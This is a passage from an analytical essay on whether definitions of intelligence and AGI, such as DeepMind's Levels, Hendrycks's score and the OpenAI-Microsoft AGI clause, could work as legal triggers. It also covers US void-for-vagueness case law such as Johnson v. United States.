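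Sceptics reply that *g* partly reflects what schools teach. Coane and colleagues note that many intelligence tests draw on skills that formal education in Western societies emphasises. Average scores also rose sharply during the twentieth century, and James Flynn, who documented the rise, attributed it to changes in the kinds of problem people regularly deal with. If the sceptics are wrong, and *g* is a real property of human brains that tests measure well, then Neisser's claim that no single quality lies behind intelligence is false.

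It wouldn't provide a sharp boundary, though. An atom with 79 protons is gold, one with 80 is mercury, and no atom falls in between. IQ test makers, by contrast, set the average at 100 and spread scores around it in a smooth bell curve, with no gap at 70, 130 or anywhere else. People with scores of 129 and 130 are almost indistinguishable. Courts that have used IQ cut-offs therefore had to base them on something other than the scale itself.

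It is also hard to extend *g* to machines, because *g* loadings are calculated from correlations among people's test scores. Researchers can look for a common factor in the test scores of AI models, but it may not be the same factor, and a test that predicts a person's other abilities well may not predict a model's as well.

### A formula for any agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this problem by defining intelligence without reference to humans. They had collected some 70 definitions from psychologists, dictionaries and AI researchers, and extracted the idea that an intelligent agent can achieve its goals in many different environments. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they turned the idea into a formula:

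Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ

The agent is π, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. An environment, μ, is any task that a computer program could generate and that gives the agent rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

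Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0 has an intelligence of 0.275. Another that scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 has about 0.266. The first agent comes out slightly ahead because it does better in the simplest environment, although it does much worse in the other two.

Nobody can calculate the measure's exact value. There are infinitely many environments, and no computer program can find K for all of them. To be sure a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would need to know what every shorter program does. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones. K also depends on the programming language, so choosing a different one can change the weights and therefore the ranking. Researchers can approximate the measure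 by testing an agent in a sample of environments, but they still have to choose a language first.

The formula shows that a definition of intelligence can be precise and apply to any machine. But it produces a score on a continuous scale and doesn't specify the score at which an agent becomes generally intelligent or superintelligent, so even a regulator who could measure this score perfectly would have to choose a threshold.

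### Uneven abilities

Judging people against the prototype of an intelligent person works tolerably well because human abilities tend to go together. Suppose two people are scored out of ten for knowledge, reasoning, adaptability and social skill. One gets 8, 8, 7 and 7, and the other gets 5, 4, 5 and 5. The first person ranks higher however you weight the four abilities. In real comparisons, one person doesn't always score higher on every ability, but scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, so reasonable choices of weights often produce similar rankings.

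An AI system might score 10, 9, 3 and 1 where a person scores 6 on everything. With equal weights, the system averages 5.75 and narrowly loses. If knowledge counts most and social skill least, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the system wins by 7.4 to 6. With those weights reversed, it loses by 4.1 to 6. Disagreements about weights, which hardly mattered in comparisons between people, decide the result here.

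People weight these things differently. When Coane and colleagues asked 402 young American adults in 2020 what being intelligent meant to them, the answers emphasised knowledge. A language model trained on much of the internet would do very well by that standard. Højer's researchers put generalisation first, and most of them thought the models of the time lacked it. A Chewa adult who expects an intelligent child to be responsible and cooperative might be unsure what it means to ask whether a chatbot is intelligent.

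An AI system could be far better than any human in one field but unable to do something that a child finds easy. It could therefore remain a borderline case of general intelligence for years, even as its strongest abilities become extremely dangerous.

### How well the first premise stands

The first premise of the argument against drawing the line was that intelligence is graded, with no sharp point at which general intelligence or superintelligence begins. The claim that intelligence comes in degrees is about as secure as any in this area. Neisser's prototype, Spearman's *g* and Legg and Hutter's formula are very different accounts, but intelligence is a matter of degree in all three.

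The claim that there is no sharp point is a little less secure. Continuous scales sometimes have natural breaks. Water boils at a particular temperature, for example, so a law about boiling water wouldn't be arbitrary. AI could have a similar break if systems became able to improve themselves without human help and progress suddenly accelerated. But a law could refer to that capability directly, without mentioning intelligence. Nothing in the psychology of intelligence suggests such a break, and AI's progress could turn out to be gradual even then.

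So the premise is probably true of "intelligence" as people ordinarily use the word, although direct evidence about its borderline cases is more limited than for furniture or vegetables. The premise doesn't automatically apply to "AGI" and "superintelligence" when an author gives them a technical definition. Mathematicians, for example, gave "odd" a precise meaning for numbers, even though the word is vague when it describes a neighbour's behaviour.

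## Do published definitions of AGI give a usable line?

A usable definition of AGI doesn't have to settle every case, as the definition of an odd number does, but two competent officials with the same test results should nearly always reach the same verdict. Most published definitions fall far short of that level of agreement. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Another definition puts AGI at the point where an AI beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A system could meet Marcus's standard years before it met the other one.

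A few researchers have tried to be more exact, and their attempts are the best candidates for a legal line.

### Levels of AGI

The best-known attempt comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. They would compare its English writing, for instance, only with that of adults who are fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. They rated some existing systems in 2023:

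| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or slightly better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | none yet |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | none yet |
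| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A legislator might choose "Competent AGI" as the trigger, since Morris and colleagues think it best matches what most people have meant by AGI, but their definition doesn't specify which tasks count or how many of them a system has to pass. In Hampton's formula for category membership, these are the list of features and the cut-off. The definition requires median performance on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues later write that the required share will probably be very high, though below 100%, and they decline to name a figure. Suppose a system reaches the median of skilled adults on 70 of a test's 100 tasks. It is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if the required share is 90%.

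The standard is also much higher than "human-level" suggests. An average surgeon is very unlikely to be an average tax lawyer, translator and programmer too, so probably no human would qualify as a Competent AGI under the 90% rule.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised a different part of the framework, its treatment of generality as all or nothing. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead proposes five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. This describes uneven systems better, but a regulator would have to locate four boundaries instead of one.

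These problems matter little when the Levels are used as a research tool. Morris and colleagues wanted to describe a path, modeled on the standard levels of driving automation, and they argue explicitly against treating AGI as a single endpoint. Lawmakers who need a single point would be using the framework for something its designers tried to avoid.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does offer an endpoint. It defines AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult, and turns this into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Its 33 authors include Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

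The score uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up by analysing a century of mental test results. The theory places general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities beneath it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad domains, give each a weight of 10%, and list tasks for the narrow abilities within each one. To test long-term memory storage, for example, you might introduce the system to somebody and ask for the person's name the next day. The scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, were:

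| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These numbers are out of date. The project's website gives scores for the same two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the 2025 table. The definition has a scale, but nobody seems to be keeping an official record of where the leading models stand on it, and a regulator would need to keep one.

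The regulator would also need to appoint a grader. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, which makes the definition harder to game. They accept that different people could give the same system different scores, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. That is fine for a research debate but works less well when a company's legal duties depend on whether its model scored 94 or 96.

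Hendrycks and colleagues also chose which abilities the scale would cover. They left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, from a list of sixteen broad human abilities. They gave the rest equal weight to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable.

### Averages and weak points

The choice of weights makes no difference at exactly 100%, because a system gets full marks overall only if it gets full marks in every domain. So 100% is a fairly clear line, at least once somebody has settled the tasks and the grading. But it is also very demanding, and plenty of well-educated adults would not reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which goes well beyond having a college degree.

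In practice people use a threshold below 100. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, has forecast a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). A system could reach 95 with full marks in nine domains and half marks in long-term memory. With any threshold below 100, the method of combining the ten scores affects which systems qualify.

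Suppose that each domain has a score from 0 to 100. Three ways to combine them are:

arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

minimum = the lowest of the ten scores

An uneven system could score 95 in nine domains and 1 in long-term memory storage, while an even one could score 70 in all ten.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system | Passes a cut-off of 65 | Passes a cut-off of 80 |
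|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 85.6 | 70 | both | only the uneven system |
| Geometric mean | 60.2 | 70 | only the even system | neither |
| Minimum | 1 | 70 | only the even system | neither |

The test results are the same in every row, so the rule determines which system counts as AGI and even which of the two is closer to it.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. But a regulatory trigger requires a yes or no answer, so a drafter who followed this advice would still have to derive one from the ten scores.

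Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter method. The argument is that general intelligence requires adequate ability across the board, because human abilities depend on one another and a complex machine is often only as good as its weakest part. An arithmetic mean ignores this by letting brilliance in one domain make up for failure in another. Fourati instead uses a family of averages:

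M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, weak domains count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, becomes the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest domain score as p falls without limit. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. Using this measure instead of the arithmetic mean lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Fourati used a slightly different total for GPT-5 from the 57% above.

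A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are. To prevent this, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% of full marks instead would give about 39%, and no experiment could show which replacement is right.

Even when no score is zero, strict rules are very sensitive to the weakest score. If the uneven system's memory score rises from 1 to 5, its arithmetic mean barely changes, from 85.6 to 86, but its geometric mean rises from 60.2 to 70.8. Two graders could easily differ by four points, so the choice of grader could decide whether the system passes a cut-off of 65.

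Fourati offers weak outside support for the measure. Versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, and these results are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. But GPT-5 also did very well on many other tests, and two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing.

The more serious question for a legislator is the line's purpose. A strict rule makes sense for identifying systems that resemble a competent adult, since we wouldn't normally describe someone who forgets everything overnight as fully able. But it may be exactly wrong for preventing disasters. The uneven system could be extremely good at designing cyberattacks and still not count as AGI because of its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, and note that some strategically important kinds of AI may arrive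 before it.

### Which people, and with which tools?

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Like Hendrycks's paper, it divides cognition into ten parts, but its ten include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what you know), and mathematics has no separate entry. It proposes giving the same tasks to an AI system and a large sample of people, then reporting what percentage of the people the system beats on each part. The paper in effect adopts the minimum rule, because it concludes that a system that lags behind humans on even one part can't match the generality of human intelligence.

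Burnell and colleagues compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues compare it with adults skilled at the task in question, and Hendrycks and colleagues with one highly proficient person. The choice makes a large difference, because a system that beats 60% of the general population at mathematics might be worse than almost every mathematician. Burnell and colleagues also don't say which result would count as AGI. They describe one system above the median on all ten abilities and another at the 99th percentile on all ten, and a drafter could reasonably choose either.

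Tools are a further difficulty because researchers disagree about how to treat them. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that a model's intelligence then depends on the software around it, much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a search tool or a very long working memory as a workaround that can hide a missing ability.

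If a chatbot saves notes about each conversation and reads them the next day, whether it has long-term memory depends on whether you assess the model alone or the whole system, including its tools. Memory storage was the only domain in which GPT-5 scored zero. If the whole system counts, a customer could push a model over a legal threshold by connecting it to a better note-storage tool, without the developer changing anything.

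### Does AGI refer to anything in particular?

Some researchers think these disagreements will never go away. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that "AGI" doesn't refer to any single, stable thing. The Levels measure performance on tasks, Hendrycks's score measures a profile of mental abilities, and the AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones considers these different quantities, so they can't be rival estimates of the same one.

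To illustrate this, Aguilera Briones takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against six approaches, using evidence from 2024 and 2025:

- A definition based purely on task performance supported the claim.
- The Levels, Hendrycks's score and Chollet's approach did not.
- An economic definition gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers.
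- The remaining approach rejects the whole idea of a yes-or-no verdict.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and acknowledges that others would have to repeat the exercise to validate it. But the disagreement among definitions is clear even without the study. In 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI, while Morris and colleagues placed the same models at the lowest level of their AGI scale.

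Different definitions of AGI can still agree about clear cases, just as Ann and Ben weighted the features of vehicles differently but agreed about the car. A system that outperformed every expert, learned new skills faster than any human, and could replace nearly all workers would satisfy every definition on the list except the one that yields no verdicts. The fact that the definitions don't all refer to the same thing causes trouble for law only when a system satisfies some of them and fails others.

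The problem is also closer to ambiguity than to vagueness, so a drafter can deal with much of it by choosing one definition and writing it down. Aguilera Briones would probably agree, since the paper is mainly about who gets to choose the definition. It recommends recording who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain from it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who can revise it. That seems right, because a company that writes the definition of AGI can also influence when its own duties begin.

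Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more mathematical argument, which is that a system can only be general relative to a particular mix of tasks. Majumdar defines a system's generality as its expected performance:

G(A) = the average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from μ

Here A is the system, Π is its score on a task, and B is its budget of computing power, time and other resources. μ is the task distribution, which determines how often each kind of task comes up. Majumdar argues that the statement that a system is AGI is undefined without a choice of μ, just as "Paris is 300 kilometres away" is incomplete without a starting point.

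Suppose a system scores 0.95 on tasks it can finish in one sitting and 0.2 on tasks that require remembering last week, and the cut-off is 0.8. If 10% of the tasks require memory, the system averages 0.875 and passes. If 30% do, it averages 0.725 and fails. At 20% it averages exactly 0.8, so an official could change the verdict by raising the share to 21%.

Majumdar proves that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can make a system lose its status as AGI. How much this matters in practice depends on how close the system is to the line. If a law uses a simple average of scores between 0 and 1, shifting 1% of the tasks can change the result by at most 0.01, so a system that scores 0.95 would still pass comfortably. Any numerical threshold has the same problem with borderline cases.

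Majumdar also proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The reasoning is similar to Turing's proof about programs that run forever. But the same limit applies to nearly every interesting question about what software does, including whether it will ever crash, and people still test software and rely on it. A regulator needs a test with a tolerable error rate, and these theorems don't rule one out.

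Majumdar's argument is probably most useful as a checklist. A law that used AGI as a trigger would have to specify the tasks, how often each one counts, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. A legislature could do this, but the trigger would then be a particular test with a particular pass mark, and "AGI" would only be a name for it. Whether tests are reliable enough to serve as legal triggers is a separate question.

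### The contract that depended on AGI

The most important binding agreement to use AGI as a trigger was a contract between OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft. According to OpenAI's website, Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology and the other commercial terms originally covered only technology short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a "highly autonomous" system that does better than humans at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues think this roughly matches their "Exceptional" level, two levels above the one that fits most other definitions. The wording leaves open which humans, how much work counts as "most", and how autonomous is "highly". It also gave the decision to a party with an interest in it, because a declaration of AGI could cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology.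 Anyone asking Aguilera Briones's questions about authorship and interest would have noticed this conflict.

According to press reports from December 2024, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the companies had agreed on a more measurable test, treating AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this confuses intelligence with commercial success, since the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. They're right that profit is a bad definition of intelligence, but it may have been a sensible term for this contract, which was about how to divide money. Profit is much easier to measure than a machine's intelligence, although the words "could generate" would still have left room for argument.

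OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in a 2024 interview that people would "probably not agree on the month or even the year" of AGI's arrival, as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

In October 2025 the two companies announced in a joint statement that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made less depend on the verdict. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived first. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but the statement didn't define AGI, so the experts would have faced the same choices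 about tasks, weights and comparison groups as everyone else.

The panel never had to make those judgments, because in April 2026 the companies announced new terms that removed the AGI clause. OpenAI's revenue payments would now run until 2030, regardless of its technological progress.

Five months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's GPT-6 Astra model might qualify as AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration to that effect would have gone to the panel, and a great deal of money could have depended on the answer. By September, a remark like this had no effect on the contract. Brockman presumably had access to all of the model's test results, but he still treated it as a borderline case.

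The episode is decent evidence that AGI makes an awkward trigger. Two sophisticated companies with excellent lawyers could define the term however they liked. They tried a verbal definition and reportedly a numerical one, appointed judges, and then dropped the clause. But their reasons may have had little to do with vagueness. Investors dislike uncertainty about who owns a company's main product, and a clear definition that was about to be met could have worried Microsoft even more than an unclear one. And since nobody ever invoked the clause, we don't know whether a panel or a court could have applied it.

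A contract also differs from a law in the harm an error can do and in how easily the terms can be changed. The clause mainly affected two companies, and an error would have cost one of them money, whereas a mistaken verdict under a criminal statute could send someone to prison. Microsoft and OpenAI could also abandon their trigger as soon as both preferred something else, and they rewrote it twice in about six months. A company can't renegotiate a statute with its regulator. A legislature that had chosen a bad definition of AGI would need a new majority to replace it, and developers would have to obey the old one in the meantime.

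## When is a law too vague to enforce?

In the United States, a developer can ask a court to strike down a statute as "void for vagueness", meaning too unclear to apply. Such challenges rarely succeed. Judges don't consider a law defective just because it has borderline cases, and most of the laws they have struck down for vagueness had some further problem.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

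The US Constitution doesn't mention vague laws. It forbids the federal government (in the Fifth Amendment) and the states (in the Fourteenth) to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Judges have concluded that punishing people under a law they couldn't have understood breaks this guarantee. To be valid, a law has to pass two tests:

1. It must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids.
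2. It must guide officials well enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement.

*Vagueness as Impossibility* (Mannheimer, 2020) discusses a Cincinnati ordinance that made it a crime for a group to gather on a pavement and behave in a way that was "annoying" to passers-by. People differ in what annoys them, so nobody could be sure of complying. Police officers could also use the ordinance against anyone whose opinions or appearance they disliked.

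A law can fail on the second test alone. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chicago v. Morales* (1999) concerned an ordinance that let police officers order suspected gang members to move on if they were standing around "with no apparent purpose". Anybody who got the order knew what to do. Six of the nine justices still voted to strike the ordinance down, because it let each officer decide whether a purpose was apparent. Only three would have done so for lack of notice alone. A regulator free to decide case by case which models count as AGI would raise the same concern, even if it warned every developer in advance.

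Neither test depends on whether the line is in a sensible place. A 65 mph speed limit gives drivers clear notice however arbitrary the number is. This is a problem for the argument against drawing the line, in which a trigger fails if its line is either arbitrary or unclear. A clear line isn't void for vagueness, but it can still break other constitutional rules, as Florida's IQ cut-off for executions did in Hall v. Florida (2014).

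### Some laws must be clearer than others

The leading case on how clear a law must be concerned Flipside, an Illinois shop that sold records, novelties and smoking accessories. The village of Hoffman Estates required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", with fines of up to $500 for violations. When the owner asked which items the ordinance covered, the village attorney advised him to clear one section of the shop "for his protection". Flipside sued before the village tried to enforce the ordinance. An appeals court agreed that the ordinance was too vague, and worried that it might apply to paper clips sold next to *Rolling Stone* magazine.

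All eight justices who took part in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982) sided with the village. The Court accepted that the ordinance was ambiguous in places and that even village officials seemed confused about some items. But Flipside, the shop challenging it, had displayed books such as *Marijuana Grower's Guide* close to pipes and rolling papers, so the ordinance clearly applied to it. Someone whose conduct a law clearly covers can't complain that it is unclear how the law applies to other people. To defeat the whole ordinance, the shop would have had to show that it was too vague in every application.

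The Court also listed features that affect how clear a law has to be:

| Feature of the law | Effect on the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It regulates business | looser | Businesses can study the law, or ask officials, before they act |
| Its penalties are civil, not criminal | looser | Mistakes have less serious consequences |
| It punishes only people who acted with a certain intent or knowledge | looser | They are less likely to be caught unawares |
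| It threatens free speech or another constitutional right | stricter | People may avoid lawful speech in order to be safe |

The intent requirement helped the village, since a shop can hardly market something for drug use without meaning to. It would help less in a law on AGI. Mannheimer points out that someone can know every relevant fact about their conduct and still not know that the law covers it. A developer could have all of a model's test scores and not know whether the model counts as AGI. A law against "knowingly" building AGI would protect developers who didn't expect their models to reach it, but other developers still wouldn't know which models the law covered.

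These features can also conflict. A law that sent AI executives to prison would be both a business regulation and a serious criminal statute, and the Court didn't explain in *Hoffman Estates* which matters more. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, is a precedent for this mixture. It carries prison sentences and forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and the Court rejected a vagueness challenge to it in 1913. Sipe argues in *The Sherman Act and Avoiding Void-for-Vagueness* (2018) that courts have since changed their reading of the Act dramatically as economic theories changed, while vagueness doctrine became more demanding. Sipe expects the Act and the doctrine to conflict eventually.

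Rice (2021), in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, proposes scrapping the list. Its categories are crude, Rice argues, because a civil penalty such as losing custody of a child can be far worse than a small criminal fine. Judges would instead set the strictness of the test by the severity of the penalty, then adjust it for the people the law governs, giving experts less protection and children more. This seems better suited to AI than the existing list, since it would take account of both the long prison sentence and the developer's expertise. But a judge would still have to decide how much weight to give that expertise, and experts on AI disagree about what "AGI" means.

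### The two uncertainties in *Johnson*

The closest precedent for a law about AI capability is a case about whether possessing a short-barrelled shotgun is a "violent felony". Samuel Johnson, a felon, pleaded guilty to possessing firearms, which usually carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Under the Armed Career Criminal Act of 1984, however, a person with three earlier convictions for violent felonies faced at least fifteen years and could get life. One of Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. Whether it counted depended on the Act's residual clause, which came after a list of burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and added any other crime whose conduct posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury" to someone else.

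An earlier decision had told judges to ignore what the particular offender had done. They had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and judge how dangerous that was. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court found that this left two things uncertain:

1. How to measure the risk. One justice had pictured an attempted burglary in which a homeowner gives chase and a fight breaks out. Another had pictured somebody shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away. Nothing in the clause showed which picture was right.
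2. How much risk was enough. The clause required a "serious" risk, to be understood in light of the four named crimes, but those crimes differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

If one judge thinks 10% of attempted burglaries end in injury, another thinks 1% do, and the cut-off is 5%, they reach opposite conclusions. They also disagree if both accept a figure of 5% but one puts the cut-off at 3% and the other at 8%. In Hampton's formula for category membership, the first uncertainty is about the score S and the second is about the cut-off c. The Court thought that either uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but held that together they made the clause too unpredictable to justify fifteen years in prison.

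The Court also counted the clause's history against it. The Court had interpreted the clause four times in nine years and kept changing its approach. It had compared one crime with the most similar crime on the list, asked whether another was "purposeful, violent, and aggressive", and relied on statistics for a third. Lower courts disagreed about what they were supposed to consider. For instance, some judges assessing the danger of a conspiracy looked only at the act of agreeing, while others asked how likely the conspirators were to carry out the plan. The Court distinguished this from ordinary disagreement about borderline cases, which even clear laws produce.

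The Court rejected the government's argument in *Johnson* that the clause must be valid because some crimes were obviously dangerous. It had once struck down a law against charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate" for groceries, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly be unreasonable. After *Johnson*, defenders of a vague AI threshold can't save it just by pointing to the clear cases at either end of the scale. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the "every application" test in *Hoffman Estates*, which Justice Samuel Alito's dissent insisted still applied.

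Dozens of criminal laws refer to "substantial risk" or "unreasonable risk", and the Court did not doubt the validity of laws that apply such a standard to what a person actually did on a particular occasion. It quoted the 1913 antitrust case on how often "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. A law against driving at an unreasonable speed is therefore enforceable, because a jury can hear how fast the driver was going and what the road was like.

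Many definitions of AGI leave both of *Johnson*'s questions open because they don't specify which tasks to test or how many a system must pass. Researchers also disagree about what to measure, much as the lower courts did. But people can test a trained model, whereas judges can only imagine the ordinary attempted burglary. A duty that applies to a finished model is therefore easier to defend than a training ban that requires officials to imagine what a model would be able to do.

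### *Dimaya* and *Davis*

Two later cases extended *Johnson* to similar wording in other laws. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the government wanted to deport James Dimaya, an immigrant with two burglary convictions, for committing a "crime of violence". The law defined this to include any felony that by its nature involved a substantial risk of force. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that definition because, like the one in *Johnson*, it required judges to imagine the ordinary case of a crime.

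The government asked for a looser vagueness test because deportation is a civil matter. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices on this point, replied that deportation was severe enough to require the strict test. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, doubted that civil laws should be held to a looser test at all. A legislature that replaced prison sentences with ruinous civil fines might therefore gain less protection from vagueness challenges than *Hoffman Estates* suggests.

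*United States v. Davis* (2019) concerned a law that lengthened sentences for using a gun in a "crime of violence", which it defined in almost the same way. According to Stanford Law School's *Vagueness Dooms Oft-Used Tool to Enhance Sentences* (2019), prosecutors had used the provision for three decades to obtain sentences of 25 years and more. This time the government tried to rely on the Court's assurance about real conduct, so it abandoned its earlier position and asked judges to look at what the defendant had actually done. Gorsuch, writing for a five-justice majority, refused because the statute's words referred to the nature of the offence, not the facts of a particular robbery. Justice Brett Kavanaugh and three others would have accepted the government's reading.

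The two sides in *Davis* disagreed about how to read the statute, but neither thought "substantial risk" would be too vague in a law that clearly applied it to real events. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2015) had already asked whether the real problem in *Johnson* was the imaginary ordinary case. *Davis* suggests it largely was, so the three decisions threaten AI laws less than a quick reading of *Johnson* would imply.

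### Is the doctrine really about vagueness?

McCarl (2014), in *Incoherent and Indefensible*, claims that the doctrine has "nothing whatsoever to do with vagueness". Vague words are common in law, and courts leave nearly all of them alone. Outside free speech cases, McCarl counts only four criminal laws that the Supreme Court had struck down as vague on their face since the New Deal of the 1930s. Three dealt with vagrancy or loitering and one with abortion. The best known was a Jacksonville ordinance against "rogues and vagabonds", "habitual loafers" and many others. In 1969, police had used it to arrest two black men and two white women for "prowling by auto" as they drove to a nightclub. McCarl thinks the justices objected to the substance of such laws and should have said so instead of complaining about the wording.

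This explains the vagrancy cases well. It works less well for *Johnson*, which was decided after McCarl wrote, because the justices were presumably not trying to protect a right to possess short-barrelled shotguns. McCarl is still right that philosophers and judges use "vague" differently. Philosophers call a term vague if it has borderline cases, while judges call a law vague if people can't work out how to apply it. Some terms with many borderline cases are easy to apply, so evidence that "intelligence" has borderline cases doesn't show that a law using the word would be void.

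Justice Clarence Thomas doubts that judges should have the power to strike down laws for vagueness. Thomas (2015) writes in *Johnson v. United States* that English and early American judges dealt with vague criminal laws by reading them narrowly. When Parliament imposed the death penalty for stealing "sheep, or other cattle", judges found the last words too loose and applied the law only to sheep. The Supreme Court first struck down a law for vagueness under the Due Process Clause in 1914. Thomas compares the doctrine to others that, in his view, judges invented to pursue their own policies. He agreed that Samuel Johnson's sentence was unlawful, but only because possessing a shotgun isn't a violent felony on an ordinary reading of the law. Hessick (2016), in *Johnson v. United States and the Future of the Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine*, warns that Thomas's approach could destroy the protection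 that fair notice gives.

Mannheimer's article in the Texas Law Review proposes a different basis for the vagueness doctrine, the principle from an English case of 1610 that a law can't require the impossible. On this view, the Court has mostly struck down laws that make guilt depend on a fact nobody can know, such as a Kentucky rule against combining to sell goods above or below their "real value", or on strangers' private reactions, as the "annoying" ordinance did. A law that refers to a community's shared standards usually survives. The article defends the doctrine only partially, since Mannheimer accepts many of the criticisms and suggests that the Court reconsider its latest vagueness decisions, which don't fit the theory. The theory is still useful to drafters of AI rules, because it may be impossible to know before training begins whether a new model will outperform humans.

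In *Vagueness and Federal-State Relations*, Joel Johnson (2023) also defends the doctrine's history, and thinks that separating federal laws from state ones clears up much of the confusion. When a federal law is unclear, the Supreme Court nearly always saves it by choosing a narrow meaning. Joel Johnson finds only two exceptions, a group of 1920s cases about the grocery-price law and the three cases that began with *Johnson*. With a state law, the Court has to accept the interpretation of the state's highest court, so it strikes the law down if that interpretation is too broad or unclear.

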